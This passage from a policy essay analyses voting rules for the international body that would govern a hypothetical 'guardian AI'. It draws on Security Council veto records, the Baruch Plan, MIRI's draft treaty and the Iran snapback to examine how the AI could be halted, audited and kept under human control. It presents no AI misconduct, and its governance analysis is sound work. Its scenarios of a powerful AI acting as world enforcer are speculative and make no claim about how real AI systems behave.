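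New talks produced the 1994 agreement (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1994), which dropped the compulsory transfers and the three-quarters rule and introduced the chambers. The Nixon administration had suggested chambers as early as 1970, according to UNCLOS Debate, a website about the treaty. The agreement also offered a permanent seat among the consumers to whichever state had the largest economy when the Convention took effect. Only the United States could meet that condition, and it would keep the seat even if another economy overtook it.

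Sources disagree about how much power this would have given the United States. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007) says that any decision that imposed a substantive obligation on the United States or affected the budget would need its consent. Opponents deny this in UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto*. Each side is partly right. As a Council member, the United States could block new mining rules and amendments alone. It could also block spending through a finance committee that works by consensus and, for now, includes the five largest contributors. On most other matters, it would need two of the three other consumers to vote with it to block a decision.

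The United States never took the seat. The record doesn't support the claim in Forethought's overview that it wanted weighted voting and refused to join without it. The United States signed the 1994 agreement that July, and Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate in October. Jesse Helms, who then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, declined to hold hearings (Sandalow 2004, *Law of the Sea Convention*). After Helms retired, the committee recommended joining in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate never voted. Opponents argued that the country already had most of the treaty's benefits and that membership would cost American companies money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* (2026).

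In April 2025, Donald Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters. The Authority replied that it alone could regulate such mining. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expects an American decision on its application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

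The case suggests that a good voting rule may not persuade a powerful state to join an organisation it can do without. But staying out of a guardian's governing body would not protect a country from the guardian. The United States would therefore have a much stronger reason to join, but also to prevent others from building a guardian without its participation.

### Hudson's binding triad

A jibe repeated in The Foreign Service Journal (2006) says the UN General Assembly stands for "one nation, one vote and no power". Richard Hudson, who ran the Center for War/Peace Studies in New York, spent years promoting a remedy called the *binding triad*. An Assembly resolution would become binding if the countries voting for it made up a majority of member states, had a majority of the world's people and paid a majority of the UN's budget. In some accounts of the plan, the first threshold is two-thirds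 of member states. Hudson tested the idea in three weekend mock sessions with diplomats from UN missions.

The budget count gives rich countries the protection that the double majority lacks. The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China pays 20%. The G7 countries, South Korea and Australia together pay about 52%, so they could block the Group of 77. The count also adjusts to economic change faster than IMF votes do. The UN revises each country's share every three years, and China's has risen from about 1% in 2000 to 20%.

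One objection is that rich countries get a veto because they are rich, even though poor countries may have more to fear from a guardian. Another is that small states also keep a veto, a problem that the World Federalist Movement – Canada (2017) raises about the Assembly's existing two-thirds rule.

The geographer Schwartzberg (2004) proposed averaging the three measures to give each state a single weighted vote. On current figures, China would have about 12.5% of the votes, the United States 9% and India 6.5%. A country that is weak on one measure could make up for it on another, and decisions would be easier to reach. But no group could be sure of blocking a decision aimed at it. Schwartzberg expected small states to accept a cut in their share of the votes from 83% to 38% because the Assembly would gain real power.

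A resolution can win a very large triple majority and still go unenforced. In 2018, the Assembly condemned the American embargo on Cuba by 189 votes to 2. The countries in favour had about 96% of the world's people and paid 77% of the budget, but the embargo continued. A guardian could enforce such votes, but it would break limits that Hudson's plan depended on. Under the plan, the UN would have no military forces of its own and no say over a country's internal affairs, and the World Court would settle any doubts. A guardian would be the strongest force in the world, and many of the dangers it watched for would be in laboratories and data centres inside national borders.

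### Which decisions could bear three majorities

Each additional majority requirement counts the same governments' votes in another way. This protects interests but does little to establish facts, because it adds no new judgments. Suppose each state in the council of nine judges a threat correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, and one state has 44% of the population.

| Votes needed | Real threats acted on | False threats acted on |
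|---|---|---|
| Any five | 98% | 2.0% |
| Five, with more than half of the people | 83% | 1.1% |
| Any six | 91% | 0.3% |

Requiring a sixth vote leads to fewer missed threats and fewer wrongful actions than adding the population count, because the count makes too much depend on one state's judgement. A plain qualified majority is therefore better for deciding whether a threat exists.

Changing the mandate is mainly a question of interests, and months of delay would usually do little harm. Requiring majorities of states, of people, and of either contributors or founders, whom MacAskill's plan already counts separately, would suit it well. An elected world assembly could provide another majority. The same rule should cover changes to the voting rule and the admission of members, since either could be used to get around it.

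Requiring several majorities makes mistakes in the mandate hard to correct. A clause that lets the guardian do too much would stay in force if the vote to repeal it missed any one of the required majorities. Founders could require three majorities to widen the guardian's powers but only one to narrow them. Members would then argue about whether a change widens or narrows those powers. For example, removing an exception for medical laboratories narrows what the laboratories may do and widens what the guardian may do.

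An attack that could succeed within hours leaves no time to gather several majorities. Under the EU's rule, a government that hasn't answered counts as opposed. If half of the 193 governments replied in time and all said yes, the proposal would still fall about ten states short. If India and China were both silent, nearly every other country would have to vote yes to reach 65% of the people. Counting only the votes cast would solve that problem, but an attacker could then jam communications or strike on a holiday and leave the decision to whichever governments happened to answer. The first response has to come under separate emergency rules, with the full body voting later on whether to continue.

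Halting the guardian shouldn't need three majorities either. With each added count, another group could keep a faulty machine running.

Requiring three majorities would not protect a state without allies either. North Korea has about 0.3% of the world's people and pays almost nothing towards the UN's budget, so a proposal to use the guardian against it could easily win all three. The United States is far stronger, but it could not by itself prevent a simple majority on any of Hudson's three counts.

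## Vetoes for the great powers

A veto would let the United States defeat any such proposal alone. The UN Charter already gives a veto to the five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States.

### Article 27 and the reasons for it

Article 27 of the UN Charter gives every Security Council member one vote. A decision on procedure needs any nine of the 15 votes. Any other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*. Read literally, this requires all five permanent members to vote yes. But since a vote on Spain in April 1946, the Council has let proposals pass when a permanent member abstains, so only a permanent member's vote against a proposal counts as a veto.

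As an exception, a member that is a party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with settling disputes peacefully. The exception doesn't cover Chapter VII, under which the Council orders sanctions and force. A great power therefore has no right to veto a call for it to negotiate with its neighbour, but it can veto sanctions or force meant to stop it from invading.

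The Charter's sponsors (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) explained the rule at the 1945 San Francisco conference, in a statement reprinted in the United Nations' *Article 27*. They argued that the great powers would have the main responsibility for keeping the peace, so nobody could expect them to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". They also pointed out that every member of the council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had a veto. The new rule limited the veto to the great powers.

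Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), by a research group that follows the Council, gives two more reasons for the veto. The League had faltered without the United States, and the veto was needed to get the great powers to join and stay. It also let each of them stop the others from going too far and perhaps causing a war between them.

Smaller states objected that the veto violated sovereign equality and would preserve the power rankings of 1945. Tom Connally, an American senator, told their delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto but had also torn up the Charter, and then he tore up his own copy.

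The sponsors wanted the veto to cover much more than votes on force. They argued that even an investigation could start a "chain of events" ending in enforcement, so the veto had to apply from the first step. They also said that a permanent member could veto a ruling that a matter was procedural. This allows a *double veto*, in which a member first blocks the ruling and then blocks the proposal. The Soviet Union did this in May 1948 to prevent an inquiry into the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. China's Nationalist government tried it in 1950 to block an invitation to its Communist rival, but the Council's president overruled it.

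### How often the great powers have used it

The permanent members had cast 320 vetoes by 7 April 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Russia and China each cast another in September over sanctions on Iran, as Massoud reported in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 30 October, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that had 11 votes in favour, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). The table adds these three vetoes to the 320.

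| Permanent member | Vetoes | Against states applying to join the UN | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, including the Soviet Union | 158 | 51 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 323 | 60 | 91 |

The Soviet Union cast most of its vetoes in the UN's early years, when Western states and their allies had a majority in the General Assembly. The United States cast its first in 1970 and has used the veto more than any other member since, usually to protect Israel. Britain and France last used theirs in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of the US invasion of Panama. China seldom vetoes alone, and in the past two decades it has cast its vetoes alongside Russia.

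The count leaves out proposals that a great power opposed but didn't need to veto. On the day of the Western Sahara vote, the United States also opposed a rival Russian draft. Only three members voted for it, so it failed without a veto, as Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*.

### Ukraine, Gaza and the 2026 war with Iran

In each of the votes below, the draft had the nine votes it needed and failed only because of a veto.

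| Date | Subject of the draft | For | Against | Abstained | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 11 | 1 | 3 | Russia |
| 30 September 2022 | Russia's referendums in occupied Ukraine | 10 | 1 | 4 | Russia |
| 18 October 2023 | Humanitarian pauses in Gaza | 12 | 1 | 2 | United States |
| 8 December 2023 | Gaza ceasefire | 13 | 1 | 1 | United States |
| 20 February 2024 | Gaza ceasefire | 13 | 1 | 1 | United States |
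| 20 November 2024 | Gaza ceasefire | 14 | 1 | 0 | United States |
| 4 June 2025 | Gaza ceasefire | 14 | 1 | 0 | United States |
| 18 September 2025 | Gaza ceasefire | 14 | 1 | 0 | United States |
| 7 April 2026 | Reopening the Strait of Hormuz | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russia and China |

The first vote came a day after Russia invaded Ukraine. The draft's supporters had changed "condemns" to "deplores" and removed a reference to Chapter VII to persuade China to abstain. China abstained, but Russia's veto alone blocked the draft. If the Council had been directing a guardian AI with a mandate to stop wars, the same vote would have kept it from intervening in the largest invasion in Europe since 1945.

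The United States said that the Gaza drafts it vetoed failed to condemn Hamas, ignored Israel's right to defend itself or did not make a ceasefire depend on the release of hostages. In March 2024 it abstained on a demand for a ceasefire during Ramadan, which passed by 14 votes to none, but the fighting continued. The veto was only part of the problem, because the Council also had nobody to enforce its decisions. Great powers now abstain on some resolutions because they expect little to come of them. If a guardian had been ready to enforce the ceasefire demand, the United States would probably have vetoed it too.

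The third case began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. Iran then blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Bahrain and other Gulf states wanted the Council to authorise force to reopen the strait, but they removed that authority from their draft before the vote, according to Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026) that the drafters had repeatedly weakened the text in the hope that Russia and China would abstain. Both countries vetoed it. The United States would almost certainly have vetoed an order to stop its own strikes.

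Diplomats call it a *pocket veto* when members weaken a draft or never put it to a vote because they expect a veto. Security Council Report blames veto threats for preventing meaningful action on atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. Nobody knows how common pocket vetoes are, because a draft usually becomes an official document only if its sponsors expect it to pass.

A veto doesn't always prevent a war. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking the Security Council to authorise it, because NATO members expected Russia and perhaps China to veto the request. A guardian that prevented unauthorised wars would have had to stop NATO. This would have made the veto much stronger than it is now, since it would have blocked action by other countries as well as by the Council.

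### Ways round the veto

When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter under a procedure called *Uniting for Peace*, which it created in November 1950 during the Korean War. Any nine Council members can refer a case to the Assembly, and the veto doesn't apply because the referral counts as procedural. The Assembly can also call an emergency session itself by simple majority. It can then recommend collective measures, including armed force, by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

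Two days after Russia vetoed the draft on its invasion of Ukraine, the Council referred the matter to the Assembly, again by 11 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions. On 2 March 2022 the Assembly demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Russia didn't withdraw, but a later Assembly recommendation led the Council of Europe to set up a register of war damage. The Assembly has recommended force under this procedure only once, for Korea in 1951, and scholars disagree about whether that recommendation merely endorsed what the Security Council had already decided.

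Uniting for Peace has survived alongside the veto because the Assembly can only recommend action. If a guardian had to obey the Assembly, two-thirds of the world's states could send it against a great power, and the veto would offer little protection. The states that introduced such a procedure might also come to regret it. The United States promoted Uniting for Peace when the Assembly leaned towards the West, but decolonisation changed the majority, and one emergency session, open since 1997, is about the actions of Israel, an American ally.

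Another remedy is already in Article 27, which requires parties to a dispute to abstain. Members obeyed it eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar counted 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Since then it has almost never been applied. After Russia's veto in February 2022, Norway said that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter". The other permanent members have generally avoided the subject, perhaps because they might have to abstain in their own disputes.

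To revive the rule, someone would have to decide what counts as a dispute and who is a party to it. Even then, the rule would not apply to decisions on sanctions or force, which the great powers left out in 1945. A guardian's founders would have to extend it to those decisions.

The newest remedy is public debate. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same subject. Liechtenstein led the campaign for the rule, and the United States, Britain and France co-sponsored it. The member that cast the veto may speak first. It doesn't have to explain its veto, but every vetoing member so far has chosen to speak.

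*Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts 58 draft resolutions that failed because of vetoes between 2000 and September 2025. Seventeen of them failed after the Assembly adopted the rule, which is about five a year, compared with fewer than two a year before. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the increase, so the rule may have deterred a few vetoes, but it hasn't made them rare.

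At the debate on 1 October 2026, China said it had voted against the Iran draft to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong". The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that these debates "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Such debates could help when a governing body is considering a change to a guardian's mandate, which can wait two weeks, but they would come far too late in an attack.

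### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority over atomic energy in which no veto would protect a violator. This proposal is the closest precedent for a guardian's governing body without vetoes. The United States then had the world's only atomic bombs, about nine of them, and expected the Soviet Union to build its own eventually. In January the General Assembly's first resolution had set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. Its members were the 11 countries then on the Security Council, plus Canada.

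In March an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, guided largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still use small amounts of safer material. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize a plant or build a secret one, and the authority's staff would probably notice in time to warn other governments. The committee did not say how to punish the offender.

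President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch thought it needed penalties. The version he presented on 14 June kept the authority and added a list of crimes, such as having a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto punishment for these crimes. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said. They would keep their vetoes on everything else.

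The plan would take effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the authority was working. Until then, it would remain the only country with atomic weapons, while other countries opened their mines and laboratories to inspectors.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite sequence. A treaty would first ban atomic weapons, and countries would destroy their stocks within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. Gromyko refused to weaken the veto, which the Soviet government considered the foundation of the UN. In July he rejected the American plan, both as a whole and in its parts.

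The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about majority rule, since Poland was its only ally on the 12-member Commission. On 30 December the Commission approved the main points of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 a draft resolution approving the Commission's work won nine of the 11 votes in the Security Council, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The General Assembly endorsed the plan that November by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but could not put it into effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

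Acheson had opposed Baruch's addition. He thought that the only real punishment for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and that each government would decide for itself whether to fight, whatever the voting rule. In his view, the addition would therefore change nothing and would make agreement less likely. Baruch answered that a ban without penalties would give honest states a false sense of safety while others cheated.

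The Baruch Plan's clause on the veto probably did not decide the outcome. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet government objected to foreign ownership of its mines and plants and to the American timetable. The plan is therefore weak evidence that a great power would accept the rest of an agreement if it could keep its veto.

Acheson's objection would largely disappear with a guardian, since the guardian could punish a great power without a world war. A clause like Baruch's would then have a real effect, so a state that expected to lose by ten votes to two would have even more reason to refuse it. The argument over timing would also return, because other countries would have to trust whoever built the guardian to hand over control, much as the Soviet Union was supposed to trust the United States in 1946 to give up its bombs later.

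### MIRI's council of two

A recent draft treaty takes the opposite approach and gives the leading powers a veto over almost everything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. A guardian AI would violate the treaty, but the draft's voting rules are still useful because they show what people who fear superintelligence think the United States and China would need to be offered.

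Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council sets policy and the budget, approves surprise inspections, and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the system day to day. Any "proactive" decision needs consensus, and if the members disagree, nothing changes. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The two may invite other countries to join their discussions and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

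The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations an AI training run can use. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse.

Waiting for the Executive Council could be dangerous if someone discovered a much more efficient way to train AI. When delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can therefore immediately change the limits on training, on research, and on the size of unmonitored groups of chips. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either member can veto that approval. The text is unclear on whether a member can also veto the change during those 30 days. If so, one member could end an emergency change within hours.

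| Decision | What one member can do alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New policy or budget | Refuse consent | No change |
| Ordinary decision of the technical body | Veto it | The decision fails |
| Emergency change to a limit | Refuse approval after 30 days | The old limit returns |
| Training run that needs approval | Have its inspector refuse | The run cannot start |

In the last two rows, one government's refusal has opposite effects on safety. It can stop a risky training run, but it can also bring back a limit that the technical body thought was too loose.

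Scher and colleagues compare their Executive Council with the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the comparison is loose because no member of that Board has a veto. They argue more convincingly that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that keeping the number of members small makes the rules easier to change. If members judge threats independently and are each right 80% of the time, a council of two that needs both votes acts on 64% of real threats and 4% of false ones. Adding a third such member with a veto reduces these figures to 51% and 0.8%.

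MIRI's draft treaty allows more members, such as other permanent members of the UN Security Council, but leaves their selection to negotiation. It also lets the United States and China each verify and enforce the agreement separately. If one vetoed action against a dangerous project, the other could still use its own spies, sanctions or, as a last resort, armed forces. A guardian AI that prevented wars would rule out armed force, so a veto over the guardian would be much harder to get around than a veto under the treaty.

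### Do the reasons for a veto hold for a guardian?

Fear of war between great powers was probably the best reason for the veto in 1945, but it is a weaker reason when a guardian AI enforces the orders. An order to use force against the Soviet Union would have meant a world war. A guardian that could disable missiles and submarines before anyone used them could enforce an order without a war. But if it missed a few submarines, millions of people could die, and nobody could safely test whether it could find them all. The fear would also be just as strong as before while the guardian was being built. Any country with nuclear weapons could threaten to bomb the data centres, and four of the nine such countries (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) have no veto in the Security Council.

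The sponsors' argument about supplying troops also mostly stops applying, because the guardian would carry out operations and no country would have to send soldiers on one it had voted against. Great powers might still provide the chips, electricity and engineers. That would give them a claim to some control over how the system works, but a much weaker claim to an exemption from the rules.

Keeping the great powers in the body would matter mainly before launch, when they could refuse to help build the guardian, start a rival project or attack. After launch, a member that left would still be subject to the guardian. Founders may therefore have to offer a veto to get an agreement, but the reason for keeping the veto would weaken once the guardian worked. The great powers would know this and would want the veto written into the system permanently.

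The great powers of 1945 had little need to worry about domination they could not escape, because even if the Soviet Union had lost every vote, it would still have had its army. If China or the United States lost a vote in a guardian's governing body, it could lose its ability to resist any later vote. This is a serious argument for protecting states strongly, but it applies at least as well to Bolivia or Vietnam, which would also have no other defense. It therefore supports limits on what the guardian may do to any country, rather than special protection for five of them.

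The strongest argument against great-power vetoes is that they would exempt the countries most able to build dangerous AI. The United States and China lead the field, and both would have a veto under the Security Council's system and under MIRI's. A guardian could shut down a small laboratory in Kenya but would need Washington's permission to act against the most advanced ones in California. The permanent members also have about a quarter of the world's people, and they use their vetoes to protect allies. Since 2000, American vetoes have stopped 17 drafts on Israel and the Palestinians, and Russian vetoes have stopped 18 on Syria, by Sievers and Daws' count.

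An exemption might be tolerable if the great powers watched each other closely and could respond, which is roughly MIRI's arrangement. It makes much less sense when there is an irresistible enforcer, because the exemption would stop it from dealing with the most likely sources of danger.

### Force, the mandate and a member's own case

The argument for a veto depends on the decision. When the governing body is considering force against a small country or a terrorist group, a great power that votes no may be protecting a friend, or it may be the only member that has noticed a mistake. In the earlier example of a council of five, the council acted on more than twice the share of real threats when it required four votes instead of five, and it still took few wrongful actions.

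A body could get close to this by requiring opposition from two great powers to block a proposal. China and Russia together vetoed 16 of the 58 blocked drafts that Sievers and Daws count, and a single member blocked nearly all the rest. Under a two-veto rule, around 40 more drafts would have passed if everyone had voted the same way. That is an upper limit, because China often abstains when Russia is already going to veto, and might have voted no if Russia had needed a second veto. The United States would lose most from the change, because no other member joined any of its vetoes in this period.

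A veto over changes to the mandate is easier to defend, because delay usually does little harm. Letting any great power block new powers for the guardian would also address much of the fear of domination. As with a triple majority, though, the veto should not cover changes that take powers away, and members would argue about whether a given change added or removed powers. If a great power could also veto the ruling on that question, it would have the double veto of 1945.

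Countries with such a veto could also block its removal. Amendments to the UN Charter need ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones, so each can keep its own veto indefinitely. Other changes are still possible, and in 1965 the Council grew from 11 members to 15 after all five had ratified the amendment. But Britain and France still have the vetoes they received in 1945, while India, which now has more than ten times their combined population, has none. A guardian's founders could make vetoes expire after, say, ten years unless a large majority renewed them. Great powers would probably resist that more than any other limit.

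A veto in a member's own case is the hardest to justify, because it lets a member block a decision against itself. It is also the veto a great power would want most. Banning it would have a limited effect, because only about five of the 58 vetoed drafts concerned a conflict in which the vetoing state was plainly a party, all of them vetoed by Russia over Ukraine or Georgia. Most of the vetoes protected an ally. Russia was fighting in Syria from 2015, so a strict definition might also cover some of its vetoes on Syria, but the American vetoes on Gaza would be harder to include.

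The governing body could compromise by taking away the accused state's vote and requiring a very large majority of the others. In February 2022, 11 of the 14 Security Council members other than Russia voted to deplore the invasion of Ukraine. That would have met a three-quarters threshold but not a four-fifths one, so the choice of threshold would have decided whether a guardian could act. The governing body could also require this very large majority only for irreversible steps, such as disarming a country.

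If an accused state loses its vote, rivals could exploit the rule by making false accusations. If any charge were enough, a rival could accuse a great power just before an important vote to stop it from voting. Two rivals could also accuse each other and leave the decision to the other members. An independent court would have to decide quickly whether the charge was serious and who was a party to the dispute, including when the suspect was a private company or an ally's laboratory. The great powers would then fight over who appointed the judges.

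## What happens when a vote fails

If the members never agreed on the judges, no court could rule on a charge, and the default rule would decide whether the accused state kept its vote. Members who liked that outcome would have no reason to compromise on the judges.

A veto has the same effect as a failed vote, because it can only block a change. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq and set no end date. Lifting the ban took a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. The ban lasted until 2003, although France, Russia and China had wanted to ease it years earlier. International lawyers call this power to keep a measure in force a *reverse veto*. If the ban had expired every year, its supporters would have needed nine votes to renew it each time, and France, Russia or China could have ended it by vetoing the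 renewal.

### How sanctions on Iran returned without a vote for them

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties to the deal were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Western governments wanted the sanctions to return if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed their return.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, avoided this by requiring a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted rather than to restore them. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on such a resolution. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless it passed, six earlier resolutions would come back into force at midnight GMT after the thirtieth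 day.

A veto could therefore only help to restore the sanctions. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto", according to Sievers and Daws (2020) in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*. One permanent member could bring the sanctions back by voting no. Any seven of the 15 members could also do it by abstaining, because that left too few votes in favour.

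In 2015, Russia and China accepted this clause, which was due to expire on 18 October 2025, although either could have vetoed the whole resolution. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, complained that it set a precedent that others could use to defeat the American veto. In *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact* (2015), Sievers and Daws answer that any similar clause would again need the consent of all five permanent members. The 2015 agreement is mildly encouraging for a guardian's founders, because it suggests that great powers that would never give up the veto in general may still agree in advance, on one subject and for a limited time, to a default that makes it useless.

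France, Germany and Britain used it on 28 August, seven weeks before then. They told the Council that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). They offered to put off the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement in September, but it set no dates, and the Europeans did not think it was enough.

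On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even without the Western vetoes. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, and their proposal failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

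The nine governments that voted no could not have imposed those sanctions in the usual way, by passing a resolution, because Russia and China would have vetoed it. If the sanctions had required a resolution, the same 15 governments with the same opinions would have left them out of force.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom argued in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* that the nine votes showed a majority wanted the sanctions back. That seems a fair description of the vote, but the rule didn't require a majority to bring them back. If 14 members had voted to keep the sanctions lifted and France alone had voted no, the sanctions would still have returned.

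### The argument moves to the trigger

Russia and China could not win the vote, so they denied that the complaint that led to it was valid. Russia's delegate told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," using the usual name for the mechanism, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

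In a statement attached to Polyanskiy's *Letter dated 29 August 2025*, the Russian foreign ministry made two main objections. The first was that the deal required disputes to go to a joint commission of its members first, and the commission had never met to consider this one. The second was that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by going along with American sanctions and keeping some of their own past October 2023. In their *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, the Chinese, Iranian and Russian representatives concluded that Resolution 2231 had simply expired that day, taking the Iranian nuclear issue off the Council's agenda.

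The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had acknowledged it the same day. Both accounts can be true, because Sievers and Daws note that the parties extended the commission's deadline indefinitely, at the Europeans' own suggestion, so the procedure began but never finished. Russia's best argument is that the deal puts a complaint to the Council at the end of this procedure, and the Europeans' best reply is that Resolution 2231 itself requires only a notification from a state that believes there is a serious breach. The UN's own staff sided with the Europeans in practice. In *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback* (2025), the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Council that the sanctions had applied again since 27 September, while noting that some members rejected this.

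The United States had tried to use the same clause in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, the president took no action, and hardly any other government treated the sanctions as restored. The clause's wording was the same in 2025, but more governments thought the complainant had the right to use it.

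States can tolerate this kind of disagreement because each decides for itself what to enforce. Russia and China don't consider themselves bound by the restored sanctions, while Europe applies them. But a guardian AI would have to treat an order as either valid or void. If an operation began automatically after a complaint, someone would have to rule on the complaint before the deadline, and the founders would need another default in case no ruling came.

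### Sanctions without monitors

The restored resolutions also brought back a sanctions committee of all the Council's members and a panel of independent experts to report on violations. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* reports that the committee has no fixed term. The panel's mandate ran only until 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

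The panel never started work, because the committee appoints experts by consensus. Russia and China apparently rejected the UN Secretariat's candidates in April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*. The same dispute left the committee without a chair.

In March the United States, which held the Council's presidency that month, took over the chair's job and drafted a report on the committee's work. The report would have gone through if nobody had objected by 9 March, but Russia and China objected. They could not stop the Council from holding the meeting planned for the report, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural matters such as an agenda. The Council approved the agenda by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2026).

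On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for a year. The vote was again 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Russia and China, which had been unable to keep the sanctions off Iran, cast the two votes against. This time those votes were vetoes, and they ended the panel that was meant to monitor the sanctions. The sanctions stayed in force, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

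| Question | Result if members don't agree | What Russia and China could do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the sanctions lifted, 2025 | Sanctions return | Vote yes and lose |
| Appoint the experts | The panel stays empty | Block |
| Hold a meeting about the sanctions | No meeting | Vote no and lose |
| Renew the panel, 2026 | The panel ends | Veto |
| Lift the sanctions again | Sanctions stay | Propose it, and probably face a Western veto |

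The September veto changed little by itself because the panel had no members throughout its year of existence, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have exposed banned dealings between Iran and its partners. Russia answered that the sanctions had never legally returned, so there was nothing to monitor.

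In 2024, a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in the same way. The United States and its allies then set up their own monitoring team, and they may do the same for Iran. Such a team can gather evidence, but governments that distrust its members have an easy excuse to ignore its findings.

This seems to be the most practical warning in the Iranian case. If founders let a guardian's orders run until somebody cancels them but require a yearly vote to renew its auditors' mandate, any state with a veto and something to hide can remove the auditors and leave the guardian running. Auditors would be safer if they stayed in office until the members agreed on their replacements. That would also keep bad auditors in place, so the body would need a way to dismiss one for misconduct.

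### Inspections with opposite defaults

The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests both allow inspections at short notice, but they deal with a divided council in opposite ways.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 12 hours to call the inspection off, and its discussions must not delay the team. Three-quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 of 41, must vote to call it off, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead when at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it.

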